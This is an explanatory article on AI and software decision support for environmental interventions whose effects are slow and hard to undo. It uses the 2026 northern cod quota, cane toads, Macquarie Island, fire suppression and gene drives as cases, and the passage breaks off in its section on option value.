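# AI decision support for environmental interventions that are slow to show results and hard to undo

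## The decisions, and what AI does in them

Environmental decision support is the use of data, models and software to help people choose an intervention. An intervention is a deliberate change to an ecosystem, a landscape or the climate, such as a harvest quota, a species release or a dam flow. *Meeting the moment* (Manley, Povak and colleagues, 2026) describes how foresters commonly used such software by the 1980s, before the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for narrow jobs like scheduling timber harvests. Software now does much more, including identifying bat species from sound recordings in Britain and firing poison at feral cats in Australia. Some interventions, such as a catch limit for cod, remain much harder to advise on than others because their effects take years to show, experts disagree about the right model, and a bad mistake may be permanent.

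### One quota

On 12 June 2026, Canada's fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, raised the commercial catch limit for northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador, from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The new limit covers one season, under Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*. Boats landed 810,000 tonnes in 1968, but the fishery collapsed in the early 1990s, and the government's moratorium lasted from 1992 to 2024.

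The scientific advice is in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), which scientists, industry representatives and conservation groups reviewed in March. It puts the weight of spawning fish at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. That is about 2.3 times the limit below which the department places a stock in its "Critical Zone". The assessment team then projected the stock forward under five levels of annual removals:

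| Removals per year (tonnes) | Chance the stock is smaller in 2027 than in 2026 | Chance it is smaller in 2029 than in 2026 | Chance of the Critical Zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 21% | 1% |
| 21,434 | 18% | 28% | 2% |
| 42,867 (the 2025–26 level) | 26% | 36% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 36% | 44% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 46% | 53% | 8% |

Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* puts total removals at more than 65,000 tonnes, including the food fishery and a foreign allocation. So the minister accepted roughly a 44% chance of a smaller stock in 2029, compared with 36% if removals had stayed the same. The Government of Canada's announcement, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), defends the decision as science-based and good for harvesters and plant workers. The conservation groups Oceana Canada and Oceans North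 (2026), which had both sent someone to the March review, objected to the decision.

It will be hard to find out who was right. The feedback delay, the time between an action and the first observation that shows its effect, is long. A bigger catch removes fish at once, but rebuilding also depends on the eggs those fish would have laid, and a cod that hatches in 2026 will not reach the age group for which the assessment reports death rates (ages five and over) until 2031. Even the immediate loss is hard to detect, since the extra 21,000 tonnes is less than a tenth of the width of the confidence interval on the stock's size. The stock also has a 21% chance of shrinking with no fishing at all, so a decline would not show whether the quota was to blame.

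The percentages come from one model, and its developers acknowledge its problems. Catches have risen recently, but fishers have not returned more of the tags that scientists attach to cod, so the tag data imply lighter fishing than the landings and surveys do. The team dropped the tag data from 2020 onwards to stabilise its estimates, and the cause of the missing tags is still unknown. Scientists also don't fully understand what causes natural deaths. Since 1995, the share of older cod that would have died each year without any fishing has ranged from about 20% to nearly 60% (converted from the assessment's rates of 0.22 to 0.88). The projections assume that capelin, a small fish that cod eat, stay at their 2024–26 average, which includes two of the best years since capelin collapsed.

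Fisheries and Oceans Canada also acknowledges that it has revised its reference points downward, so that the stock's apparent status has improved faster than its actual weight would justify. Oceana calls this shifting the benchmarks. The two sides largely agree on the fact but differ over what to do about it. Such a situation is called deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or its probabilities.

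The harm from a wrong decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it within the period that matters to the decision without unacceptable expense or sacrifice. By that standard, the 1990s cod collapse was irreversible for the people who fished then, even though the cod partly recovered. The moratorium lasted 32 years, most of a working life, with only limited inshore fishing during that time.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

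Some irreversible changes happen when a system passes a tipping point, a level of pressure beyond which it shifts to a different state on its own. Shallow lakes are the standard example. Rooted plants hold down the mud and keep the water clear. Fertiliser running off farms feeds algae, and for years little visibly changes. Eventually the algae shade out enough plants that the mud starts to lift. The murkier water kills more plants, and the lake turns green even if the runoff stops increasing.

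A system shows hysteresis when removing the pressure that caused a shift does not bring back the old state. In a hypothetical example, a lake turns green when its phosphorus load reaches 100 kilograms a year. Cutting the load to 90 does not clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear at that level are gone. The lake may stay green until the load falls to 40.

Something similar may be happening in Tasmania. Warmer seas have let long-spined sea urchins spread south, where they graze kelp forests down to bare rock, and researchers describe the resulting "barren" reefs as long-lasting, according to Xinhua's *Starfish, urchins devastate Australia's reefs, scientists warn* (2026).

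Cod are a less clear case. Fishing has killed less than 5% of older northern cod a year since 2004, yet the spawning stock stalled from 2016 to 2024. Boats fishing a separate stock off southwestern Nova Scotia landed 466 tonnes in 2024–25, the least on record, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) puts the spawning stock there at 24% of its critical limit. Either hysteresis or a second pressure that nobody has removed could produce this pattern, and the department's scientists suspect a food shortage in Newfoundland's waters. To overcome hysteresis, managers have to cut fishing far below the level that did the damage, but a food shortage may keep the stock down however little fishing they allow.

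### Why the difficulties compound

Managers can tolerate slow feedback if they can undo what they did, since a mistake then mainly wastes time. They can also tolerate not knowing where a threshold is, if they would see at once that they had crossed it and the system would recover. They can even tolerate the risk of irreversible change if they know the threshold that triggers it.

When all of these are combined, the usual remedy of watching and adjusting stops working. In a hypothetical fishery, managers raise the catch by 10% a year for as long as the surveys look fine, and overfishing takes five years to show. At some point the catch passes what the stock can bear. The surveys still look fine, so the increases continue, and when the first bad survey arrives the catch is about 60% above the level that started the damage. The delay hid the error, and managers couldn't stop at the threshold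 because nobody knew where it was. If the stock has tipped by the time of that survey, cutting the catch back does not undo the damage.

The good surveys also did harm, because for five years they looked like evidence that the increases were safe. Any software trained on them would also have classed the increases as safe.

### Writing the decision down for a computer

Much of the technical work on these problems starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a cod fishery, the state might be the number of fish at each age, and the action is the year's quota. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible stock next year, given this year's stock and quota. The reward is a score for the year, perhaps the value of the fish landed minus a large penalty if the stock collapses. Solving an MDP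 means finding a good policy, in the technical sense of a rule that assigns an action to each observed state.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so anything that works slowly has to be part of the state. If the modeller leaves out the young fish, the model contains no feedback delay through breeding, and a policy computed from it does not account for that delay.

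Nobody observes the true number of cod. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker has only partial information about the state, so they assign probabilities to the possible states and revise them after each survey. An action can then be worth taking partly for the information it will provide. POMDPs fit environmental problems better than MDPs do, but they are much harder to solve.

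Reinforcement learning (RL) computes a policy by trial and error. The program tries quotas, records how the years turn out, and shifts toward the choices that brought higher rewards. Learning this way on a real stock might mean collapsing it many times, so the trials usually run in a simulator, and any mistakes the simulator's builders made about cod end up in the policy.

### What AI does in 2026

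*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025), a report on sustainability research that draws on over 8,500 publications, divides the uses of AI into data collection, prediction and decision-making. Decision-making needs dividing further, because advice that a manager can ignore is very different from a machine that acts on its own. It helps to separate four roles: forecasting, recommending, supplying a policy that people apply, and acting in the field. "AI" is a loose label in all four, and some of the systems that managers rely on use ordinary statistics or older optimisation methods.

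**Forecasting** here includes detecting what is already there. On the Great Barrier Reef, outbreaks of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish spread as currents carry their larvae from reef to reef. *Empirical Decision Support* (Fletcher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-warning dashboard that combines starfish DNA in seawater, diver surveys and data on the larvae's food. During planning for 2024–25, the dashboard flagged an outbreak building near Lizard Island and Cape Grenville, and managers moved control effort north. This is the developers' own account, but in January 2026 the Reef Authority, which manages the marine park, confirmed that an outbreak was emerging in the north and that it had repositioned part of its fleet.

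Machine learning in the narrower sense is mostly used for detection. In the British Bat Survey, volunteers leave out recorders, a program called BatDetect2 identifies the species, and ecologists check the uncertain identifications before the results are used to estimate national population trends. The review *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey as its model of responsible practice, and finds little consensus on how managers should act on such outputs.

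The starfish project's second tool is an app that **recommends** which sites the culling crews should dive, in what order, and when a reef is finished. A reef counts as finished once starfish are sparse enough for coral to grow faster than they eat it, so these managers have an agreed threshold and a quick way to check it, which the cod managers lack. Fletcher and colleagues could also test the programme's existing rules against its records. When surveyors had seen only feeding scars, starfish were already below the threshold about three-quarters of the time, so scars alone are a poor reason to send in divers. People still choose the reefs. More than 50 managers, scientists and operators met to set the priorities for 2026–27, according to the Reef Authority.

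Manley and colleagues write that decision-support tools have become central to choosing where to thin or burn forests in the western United States, and in what order, and that these choices often have irreversible consequences. Putting out every fire protects houses in the short term but prolongs the hazard elsewhere in the forest, so a tool that scored only the next few seasons would wrongly favour doing so. The researchers call the tools indispensable, though some of them build such tools.

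**Supplying a policy** is rarer. The best example is Adaptive Harvest Management, the programme the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used to set American duck-hunting rules since 1995 (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service 2005). It keeps several rival models of the duck population and gives each a weight. An optimisation over the weighted models selects the year's regulations, and after the next count the models that predicted better gain weight (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Adaptive Harvest Management*). This is a form of adaptive management, in which each decision also tests the models behind it. The programme is still running, with a report for the 2026 season. According to Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, the latest counts and model outputs point to liberal seasons again in 2027–28.

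Mistakes in regulating duck hunting, however, are unlikely to do lasting harm. A mallard can breed at a year old, and officials can tighten the rules the next season. The scientists whom Ducks Unlimited reports on also think that water on the prairies affects duck numbers far more than hunting does. Thirty years of success with ducks is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for cod.

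**Acting in the field** means the software carries out the intervention without anyone approving each act. The Felixer is a solar-powered box that recognises a cat with laser sensors and an AI camera, then squirts poisonous gel onto its fur for the cat to lick off. Northern Territory wildlife staff flew twelve of them into a national park by helicopter to protect a critically endangered rock-rat and a rock-wallaby (Northern Territory Government, *Cutting edge technology used in the fight to protect native wildlife*). In Western Australia, a trial in 2020–23 cut cat activity by up to 49% over 15 weeks. Cat activity fell again in a larger trial with AI-upgraded units, which ran for just over a year across 2025 and 2026, according to Page's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*. Page runs a land-management group that supported both trials. The analysis is unfinished, and Page notes that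 neighbouring cats or foxes may move in once the resident cats are dead. Any benefit to native animals takes much longer to establish than a kill, which registers immediately.

Felixers also operate under tight limits. Each holds 20 poison cartridges, but the Australian regulator normally allows only ten at a time, according to PestSmart's *Felixer grooming traps* (2020). 4S's *The bush turkey among the cats*, an essay on misrecognition and the skill the work demands, describes the machines as "anything but 'set and forget'" for the people who run them. The guidance page *Feral cat management tool* explains that Felixers are currently used in small areas of high value, and that researchers are still studying whether they could work across whole landscapes.

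Robots that kill starfish should not be cited as another example, at least for 2026, though they often are. Engineers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built one in 2015 that could find and inject starfish by itself, according to QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans*. A successor, RangerBot, was ready for testing on the reef in 2018, but Queensland Science Network's *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef* (2024) found no online mention of it injecting anything after that year. In January 2026 the Reef Authority was using six vessels, each with six to ten divers, and control still relied on divers in December, according to Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026).

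Several widely discussed ideas are even less developed. *Large Language Models for Marine Protected Area Design and Management Planning* (Tuda, Sims and Maina, 2026) proposes building language models into the software that planners use, and illustrates the idea with a conceptual framework. Ammar and colleagues judge off-the-shelf language models still unreliable for conservation evidence, although early trials under controlled conditions found some comparable to experts at retrieving information. Digital twins, virtual copies of a place that are kept up to date with live data, already exist for conservation, notably at the Dangermond Preserve. But *Conservation-focused digital twins* (Wright, 2026) describes the field as still emerging, and places AI-augmented management at the far end of a maturity scale that begins with collecting data. The ecological "foundation models" in the University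 of Oxford's *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI in ecology* would learn how species interact and forecast how ecosystems respond to pressure, but in November 2026 they were a research plan and no model had been finished.

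## Sorting the decision: questions to ask first, and cases where they were missed

Learning by doing suits only some problems, but agencies often call a programme "adaptive" because the approach sounds sensible for almost any of them. An agency can usually find out whether it suits a problem before anyone builds a model. *Governing for Learning* (Johnson and Pine, 2026) gives seven questions for this, taken from a technical guide to adaptive management that Williams, Szaro and Shapiro wrote for the U.S. Department of the Interior in 2009.

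### Seven questions about learning

1. Does the decision-maker have legal authority over the problem?
2. Will the decision come up again, or is it a one-off?
3. Can the people affected compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives?
4. Can someone list a finite set of options?
5. Can scientists build plausible models of how the system will respond, and quantify the uncertainties that affect the choice?
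6. Can monitoring track the state of the system, test the predictions and measure progress?
7. Can managers change course later because of what they learn?

If any answer is no, Johnson and Pine advise considering another method. They also think adaptive management is a poor fit where there is almost nothing left to learn, or where the uncertainty is deep.

Some uncertainties do not affect the choice. Suppose two models disagree about how fast trout grow below a dam, but the same water release is best under both. Years of monitoring could settle the question without changing what the operator does. The Interior Department's original nine-step checklist, the *Problem-Scoping Key for Adaptive Management*, has a separate step to check for this. If uncertainty about the effects does not complicate the decision, adaptive management is unnecessary.

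Four of the questions correspond to parts of a Markov decision process. The options are its actions, the models supply its transition probabilities, the objectives become its reward, and monitoring supplies the observed state. A program will compute a policy from any reward, and the output will look just as authoritative if half the people affected reject that reward, so people have to settle the objectives before the software runs.

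Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer the questions in writing and have a senior manager sign off on the answers. They expect this rule alone to eliminate most programmes that are adaptive in name only. They base this prediction on their own experience and have no data to support it, but the rule would take little effort to try.

Williams and colleagues also sort methods by how uncertain managers are about the effects of their actions and how much control they have over the system. Managers with a lot of control and little uncertainty can compute the best policy. If they have a lot of control but are very uncertain, adaptive management fits. If they have little control, they can hedge when the effects are fairly predictable and plan for several scenarios when they aren't. Neither scale measures how long the effects take to appear or whether anyone can reverse them.

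### Three more, about time and permanence

The U.S. Department of the Interior guide does discuss these problems elsewhere. An agency can remove a particular dam only once, although the results may help it decide about other dams in the same watershed. Foresters may wait decades to measure the response that matters. And some actions could wipe out a rare species. But a decision can pass all seven questions and still be one where the lesson arrives too late, so slow and permanent interventions need three more:

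8. Can managers undo the action, and can they undo its effects?
9. How long will it be until the effects show?
10. Can the harm become permanent before then?

Whether an action can be undone and whether its effects can be undone are separate questions. Canada's fisheries minister can lower the northern cod quota next summer, but that won't bring back the fish that boats caught this summer.

A rough inequality captures the timing. Let $D$ be the feedback delay, $R$ the time managers need to agree on a correction and make it work, and $P$ the time from the action until the harm is permanent. Learning by acting is safe only if

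$$D + R < P.$$

In a hypothetical marsh, a manager raises the water level to help ducks. The reeds start dying after three years, the manager needs another year to get permission and lower the water, and the buried seeds that could regrow the reeds rot after six years. The manager can try this because the water can be lowered by year four, before the seeds rot. But if surveyors visit only every four years, they may not see the dying reeds until year seven, when the seeds have already rotted, so the experiment is no longer safe.

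Managers rarely know $P$, so they should use the shortest value they find plausible. They can sometimes shorten $D$. Williams and colleagues suggest using models to predict intermediate results, so that managers can check those without waiting for the final one. A forester might measure seedlings after three years instead of timber after sixty. This helps only if the early measure tracks the later one.

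Learning from an experiment can also conflict with safety. According to the guide, field monitoring seldom detects subtle differences, so an experiment has to make a dramatic change to teach anything, and imprecise monitoring can even produce evidence for the wrong action. In a system with a hidden threshold, a change large enough to learn from may also do lasting harm. Spreading small trials over many similar sites helps, because repetition makes modest effects easier to detect. A manager with fifty ponds can do this, but a manager of northern cod cannot, because there is only one stock.

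Finally, all ten questions apply to doing nothing. Williams and colleagues point out that the status quo may be as risky as the alternatives, or riskier. Falling water levels in Lake Powell have made it easier for non-native fish to pass through Glen Canyon Dam, and the river below has warmed. If smallmouth bass establish themselves in the Grand Canyon while managers study the problem, the delay will have been an irreversible mistake.

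### Cane toads: a release with no way back

By 1935, Queensland's sugar growers had been losing cane for decades to white grubs, the larvae of up to 13 species of native beetle. The state's sugar research bureau had spent about 25 years testing insecticides, parasitic fungi, native insects and other remedies without finding one that was both effective and affordable. Its entomologist Reginald Mungomery believed that large, poisonous cane toads had solved similar problems in Hawaii and Puerto Rico. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, Mungomery brought 101 live toads from Hawaii to an experimental farm in far north Queensland on 22 June. The toads bred in an enclosure, and the bureau released 2,400 on 19 August, 58 days after the first ones arrived.

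There is no evidence that anyone at the bureau first checked whether the toads ate the beetles. Nobody studied the likely effects on wildlife either, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*. The bureau already had toads in an enclosure, so it could have run a feeding trial cheaply. Its scientists also had reason to doubt the plan, because the grubs live underground and the adult beetles fly, while toads hunt on the surface.

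Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, warned publicly that the toad might become "as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". The federal health authorities banned further releases in December 1935, but the prime minister lifted the ban in September 1936 after growers and the Queensland government lobbied against it. Even a permanent ban would not have removed the toads already in the wild.

Carelessness alone does not explain these oversights. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* describes how the national science body endorsed the plan and how eminent scientists dismissed Froggatt's fears as "decidedly pessimistic". They also had a recent success to cite, as a moth from Argentina had brought the invasive prickly pear under control after its release in 1926. But the moth is a specialist that eats cactus, and the scientists applied the evidence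 from its success to the cane toad, a generalist that eats almost anything it can swallow.

The feedback was very slow, partly because hardly anyone looked for it. The first survey of the toads' effects on Australian wildlife came out in 1975, and no one evaluated whether the toads had helped the sugar industry until 2020. That year, Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found no significant rise in sugar production after the release. They suggest that the toads may have protected the pest beetles by eating ants and poisoning lizards that preyed on them. Rodents that eat cane, and can eat toads without harm, may also have multiplied.

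Toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres. Yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards that die when they eat toads, declined by over 90% after the toads reached them and remain rare, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*. Lace monitors, however, are still common in many places that toads colonised long ago. The toads are still moving west by an estimated 40–60 kilometres a year. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* quotes the Australian government's view that a method of controlling them across the country is unlikely ever to exist. In November 2026, The Queenslander reported the removal of a single stray toad in Adelaide (*Cane toad’s removal a ‘huge relief’ for southern state*).

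The bureau did not ask whether it could undo the effects of releasing the toads. It clearly could not, which would have justified keeping them in their enclosure until someone had tested whether they ate the beetles.

### Macquarie Island: removing one pest and releasing another

On Macquarie Island, halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica, managers had a much better plan but still got a bad result they hadn't expected. Sealers had brought cats and rabbits there in the nineteenth century. The rabbits stripped the vegetation, and managers released the myxoma virus to control them. Rabbit numbers fell from about 300,000 in 1977 to 30,000 or fewer by the late 1980s. Cats were killing burrowing seabirds, so managers set out to remove the cats too. They intensified the effort in 1996 and had killed the last cat by 2000.

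Between 2001 and 2005 the rabbits came back fast. They grazed the island's tall tussock grass and large-leaved herbs down to stubble, and steep slopes began to erode.

In 2009 the ecologist Dana Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the removal of the cats and estimated that vegetation had changed across nearly 40% of the island since 2000. John Dowding and colleagues replied the same year that this overstated the cats' role and gave too little weight to the virus becoming less effective. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a later paper on the island's albatrosses, lists four contributing causes: the loss of the cats, weaker control by the virus, a warmer climate, and more food from plants that had been recovering for twenty years.

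Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, because they overlapped in time and there was no island like Macquarie where the cats stayed for comparison. The lesson for managers elsewhere depends on which cause mattered more. If the cats had been keeping rabbit numbers low, the mistake was removing the cats before the rabbits. But if the virus was failing anyway, rabbit numbers would have surged even with the cats there, and the mistake was relying on one method of control.

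Booderee National Park, on mainland Australia, offers a partial parallel. Wallabies became extremely abundant there after managers poisoned introduced predators. In *Unintended Consequences of Invasive Predator Control in an Australian Forest*, Dexter, Hudson and colleagues (2013) compared 16 fenced plots with 18 open ones after a fire to isolate the wallabies' effect on plants. One welcome effect was that browsing suppressed bitou bush, an invasive shrub. But the comparison could not show how much of the increase in wallabies was due to the poisoning, and the link between predator control and herbivore numbers is also what is disputed on Macquarie.

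The cats on Macquarie ate a great many rabbits, a warning sign that removing the cats would leave more of the rabbit control to the virus. The managers did not adequately answer the question about plausible models. They needed a model that included rabbits, cats, seabirds, plants and the virus together, and that covered the possibility that the virus would become less effective. They also needed a plan they could carry out quickly if rabbit counts rose.

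Instead the correction took most of a decade. Bad weather stopped a first attempt to drop poison bait from helicopters in 2010, and the main drop came in 2011, after the release of a second rabbit virus. Hunters and dogs then searched for survivors. In 2014 managers declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice. The work cost about A$25 million, and the vegetation has recovered strongly. Removing the cats also helped the seabirds, so the original decision may still have been right.

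Whether harm can be reversed often depends on how much land it affects. A$25 million was an acceptable price for clearing Macquarie, a remote island of about 128 square kilometres. Cane toads occupy more than 9,000 times as much land, and no comparable effort could clear them from northern Australia.

### Northern cod: a count that looked better than the stock

The collapse of northern cod is the hardest of these cases to dismiss as someone else's mistake, because the fishery met most of the conditions in a screening. The government had legal authority, set quotas every year, and had scientists, models and surveys, but it lacked a reliable count of the fish.

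During the 1980s the department's scientists relied partly on how much cod commercial trawlers caught per hour, which can stay high while a stock shrinks. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of cod are spread evenly over ten fishing grounds, then half die and the survivors gather on the best five. Each of those five grounds still holds 100 tonnes, so trawlers there catch as much per hour as before. Better sonar and nets make the catch rate even more misleading.

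Inshore fishers, who wait for cod to come to the coast, reported that their catches were falling. In 1986 their association commissioned biologists at Memorial University to check the official figures, and the biologists concluded that the department was overestimating the stock. By early 1989 the department's own scientists had lowered their estimates so much that the government's harvest rule implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, compared with the 1988 limit of 266,000. Ministers set the new limit at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants immediately.

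In July 1992 the government closed the fishery for what it said would be two years. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. Forward (2026), in *In cod we trust*, reports that the fish plant in Port Union had about 1,000 workers before the moratorium and 200 after it reopened to process shrimp.

A rise in natural deaths contributed to the collapse along with overfishing. The latest assessment by Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that natural deaths peaked around 1992–94 at a rate that would have killed about 92% of older cod in a year without any fishing (converted from the assessment's rate of 2.5). The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the cod's main food, collapsed in 1991. Assessments in the 1980s had assumed a constant and much lower natural death rate, so the models were wrong as well as the count. Heavy fishing had already thinned the stock, which left it less able to withstand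 the worse conditions. *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* describes recoveries from overfishing as often slow and unpredictable, and this fishery did not reopen, even cautiously, until 2024.

The reopening also depended on a change in the limit that marks the Critical Zone. In 2019 the department put the spawning stock at 398,000 tonnes, or 48% of the limit, according to *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries*, which implies a limit of roughly 830,000 tonnes. The 2026 assessment implies a limit of about 238,000 tonnes. Against the old limit, the stock that ministers now call healthy would be at about 65% and still critical. The comparison is rough because the department also changed its model, and cod biology has changed too. The lower limit may be a better one, but anyone who trains or tests software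 on a label like "healthy" should know that its meaning changed this much within seven years.

The commercial quota has more than tripled from 18,000 tonnes in 2024, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. It has risen from about 5% to 11% of the estimated spawning stock. Managers raised it twice before they could see how the first season affected the next generation of adult fish.

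There is a reasonable case for the increases. Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University, told Forward that boats take about 5–7% of the stock a year, compared with a widely accepted standard of about 20%. The 5–7% seems to describe last year's catch, since the Government of Canada puts the harvest rate under the new quota at 12%, still well below 20%. But this stock's natural death rate has swung so widely that staying below a general standard is only limited evidence that the quota is safe.

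The old question about monitoring also remains open, because nobody directly measures the recreational catch. The department used to estimate it from returned tags, at an average of 1,921 tonnes a year for 2006–19, but stopped when the tag returns became unreliable. It has since opened the recreational fishery seven days a week. Oceans North asked the government to hold total removals at 42,867 tonnes until growth had been sustained for longer.

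Neighbouring cod stocks show how long a bad outcome can last. The department will not allow directed commercial fishing of northern Gulf cod until at least 2029. The stock off Newfoundland's south coast is at its lowest level on record and shows no sign of recovery, according to Fagan's *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (2026).

### Fire suppression: quick success and slow harm

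In August 1910, fires burned about three million acres of Idaho and Montana in two days and killed at least 85 people, most of them firefighters. The U.S. Forest Service concluded that it had to put fires out early. In 1935 it adopted the "10 a.m. policy", under which crews aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it.

This worked by the measure the agency used. Crews got better at catching fires, and much less forest burned for several decades. The feedback was quick, frequent and favourable, unlike the feedback on cod quotas or cane toads.

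The harm from putting out fires built up slowly. Many dry pine forests in the West used to burn every five to 25 years, in low fires that cleared brush and saplings and left the big trees alive. Indigenous people lit many of those fires on purpose. Without these fires, stands of a few dozen large trees per acre filled in with hundreds of small ones, which can carry flames from the ground into the crowns of the old trees. Each fire a crew put out made the forest slightly more likely to burn severely later, and nobody counted that added risk in the crew's record.

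Some timber owners in California argued for regular "light burning" in the 1910s, but the Forest Service rejected the idea in the 1920s. In 1943 Harold Weaver, a forester with the Indian Service, published an article arguing that keeping fire out of ponderosa pine forests was filling them with dense thickets and raising the fire danger. The Forest Service did not drop the 10 a.m. policy until 1978.

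The Forest Service asked when the benefits would show, but not when the damage would. It counted burned acres, but it also needed to count saplings. An action's benefits can show quickly while its damage takes a very long time to appear. An agency has to answer the timing questions for both, and if it monitors only one, it will learn much less about the other.

Suppression also distorts the evidence. Crews stop about 98% of fires while they are small, and the ones that escape tend to burn in the hottest, driest and windiest weather. People remember those fires, and they fill the damage records, so fire looks more destructive than it would if the mild ones had been left to burn. A model trained on those records would learn the same bias.

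This account does not fit high, wet western forests, which naturally burn only once in a century or more and which decades of suppression have changed much less. Warming has also dried out fuels everywhere and would have made fires worse under any policy. Where suppression did the damage, crews can partly reverse it by thinning trees and lighting controlled fires, but the area to treat is huge. In 2022 the Forest Service proposed treating up to 50 million more acres within ten years. If a severe fire comes before treatment and kills the trees that would have supplied seed, shrubs may take over, and putting out later fires will not bring the pines back.

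### Matching the decision to a method

Some decisions, such as setting a duck-hunting quota, are easy to classify. Officials revise the quota every year using new counts, so they can learn by acting, as the American duck-harvest programme does.

A change in dam flow usually belongs in the same group, though removing the dam does not. The operator can reverse a flow change within hours and repeat it in later seasons. Its effects on water temperature show almost at once, but effects on fish take longer. For Glen Canyon Dam, Johnson and Pine recommend that managers write down rival explanations, choose monitoring that can distinguish between them, and specify in advance how their actions will change as evidence comes in. They observe that institutions under pressure tend to demand one authoritative prediction instead. A flow change would not belong in this group if it might let an invasive species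 establish itself or kill the last fish of a rare species before surveyors noticed.

A gene-drive release is at the other extreme. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that copies itself into the matching chromosome, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. If $q$ is the drive's share of all copies of the gene, then with a perfect drive, random mating and no cost to the animals that carry it, the share in the next generation is

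$$q' = 1 - (1 - q)^2.$$

Starting from one copy in a thousand, the drive reaches about 64% of copies after ten generations and 98% after twelve. Twelve generations take one year for an insect that breeds every month. Surveyors would have to detect the spread, and managers would have to agree on a response, while the drive was still rare. Managers would then need a way to stop it, which might mean releasing a second drive. A drive can also cross borders, so the country that releases it may lack authority over much of the area it affects.

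This points to a contained trial, first in laboratory cages. A cage trial can show whether the drive spreads as designed and how quickly resistance evolves, but not what happens to the predators of the target species, so passing it does not by itself justify a release. But if the target is a mosquito that spreads malaria, people die during every year of delay, so the risk of not releasing also has to count. Drives designed to die out after a few generations could make a limited field trial possible. Some interventions, such as cooling the planet with reflective particles, have no contained version.

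The further increase in the cod quota is harder to classify. Ministers revisit it every year, like the duck decision, but its effects on breeding show much later. Scientists can also investigate the unexplained tag returns without catching more fish. The delay and the chance to investigate first make it more like the decisions where managers should consider waiting, though waiting costs harvesters income and the department projects a low risk of an early return to the Critical Zone.

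Managers may need to sort a decision again as they learn more, since a good trial can justify a release that they should not have attempted before it. The table assumes that the effects are uncertain enough to matter. If they are not, managers can compute the best action.

| Type of decision | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It recurs, managers have real control, and they would see and correct a mistake before the harm became permanent | Learn by acting | A duck-hunting quota; most dam-flow changes |
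| Managers could not undo it, useful information will arrive without it, and delay costs little | Wait | Removing a second dam while results from the first come in |
| Managers have to do something, but they control little of the outcome or cannot agree on a model | Plan for many futures, and prefer options that do tolerably well in all of them | Choosing which forests to protect as the climate warms |
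| Managers could not undo it at full scale, but a small version that cannot escape would answer an important question | Run a contained trial | A gene-drive release, starting in cages |
| The worst case is unacceptable, no safe trial could rule it out, and people can live with the status quo | Do not act | Releasing a predator that eats almost anything to control a crop pest |

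## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Waiting causes losses, such as a year's crops, a season's catch or some of the last animals of a rare species. It is worthwhile only if managers learn something in time to use it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to value that chance to learn. This quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the next decision.

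### The argument for keeping the choice open

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out a simple version of the argument. A planner decides now, and again later, whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent. At the first decision, the planner knows the benefits for the first period but not for the second. The planner will learn the second-period benefits before the second decision, whether or not anyone has developed the land, perhaps because botanists have studied its plants.

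If the planner develops now, the botanists' findings can't improve the result, because the land is already gone.

If the planner keeps the land, the findings can help. Let $K$ be the later benefit of keeping it and $D$ the later benefit of developing it. A planner who expects to learn nothing picks the option with the higher average and gets $\max(E[K], E[D])$, where $E$ means the average weighted by probability. A planner who will learn both values before choosing can pick the better option in every case, and gets $E[\max(K, D)]$ on average. Picking the winner each time can't do worse than backing the same option every time, so

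$$\text{quasi-option value} = E[\max(K, D)] - \max(E[K], E[D]) \geq 0.$$

Learning adds this amount to the value of keeping the land but nothing to the value of developing it. The prospect of learning can therefore only make the planner less willing to develop now, which economists call the irreversibility effect. This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages leaves out option value, the value of waiting to learn more, and may develop too soon. Fisher admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, have done this. Fisher also shows that the formula for option value is equivalent to one for a firm's option to postpone building a factory.

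### A wetland in numbers

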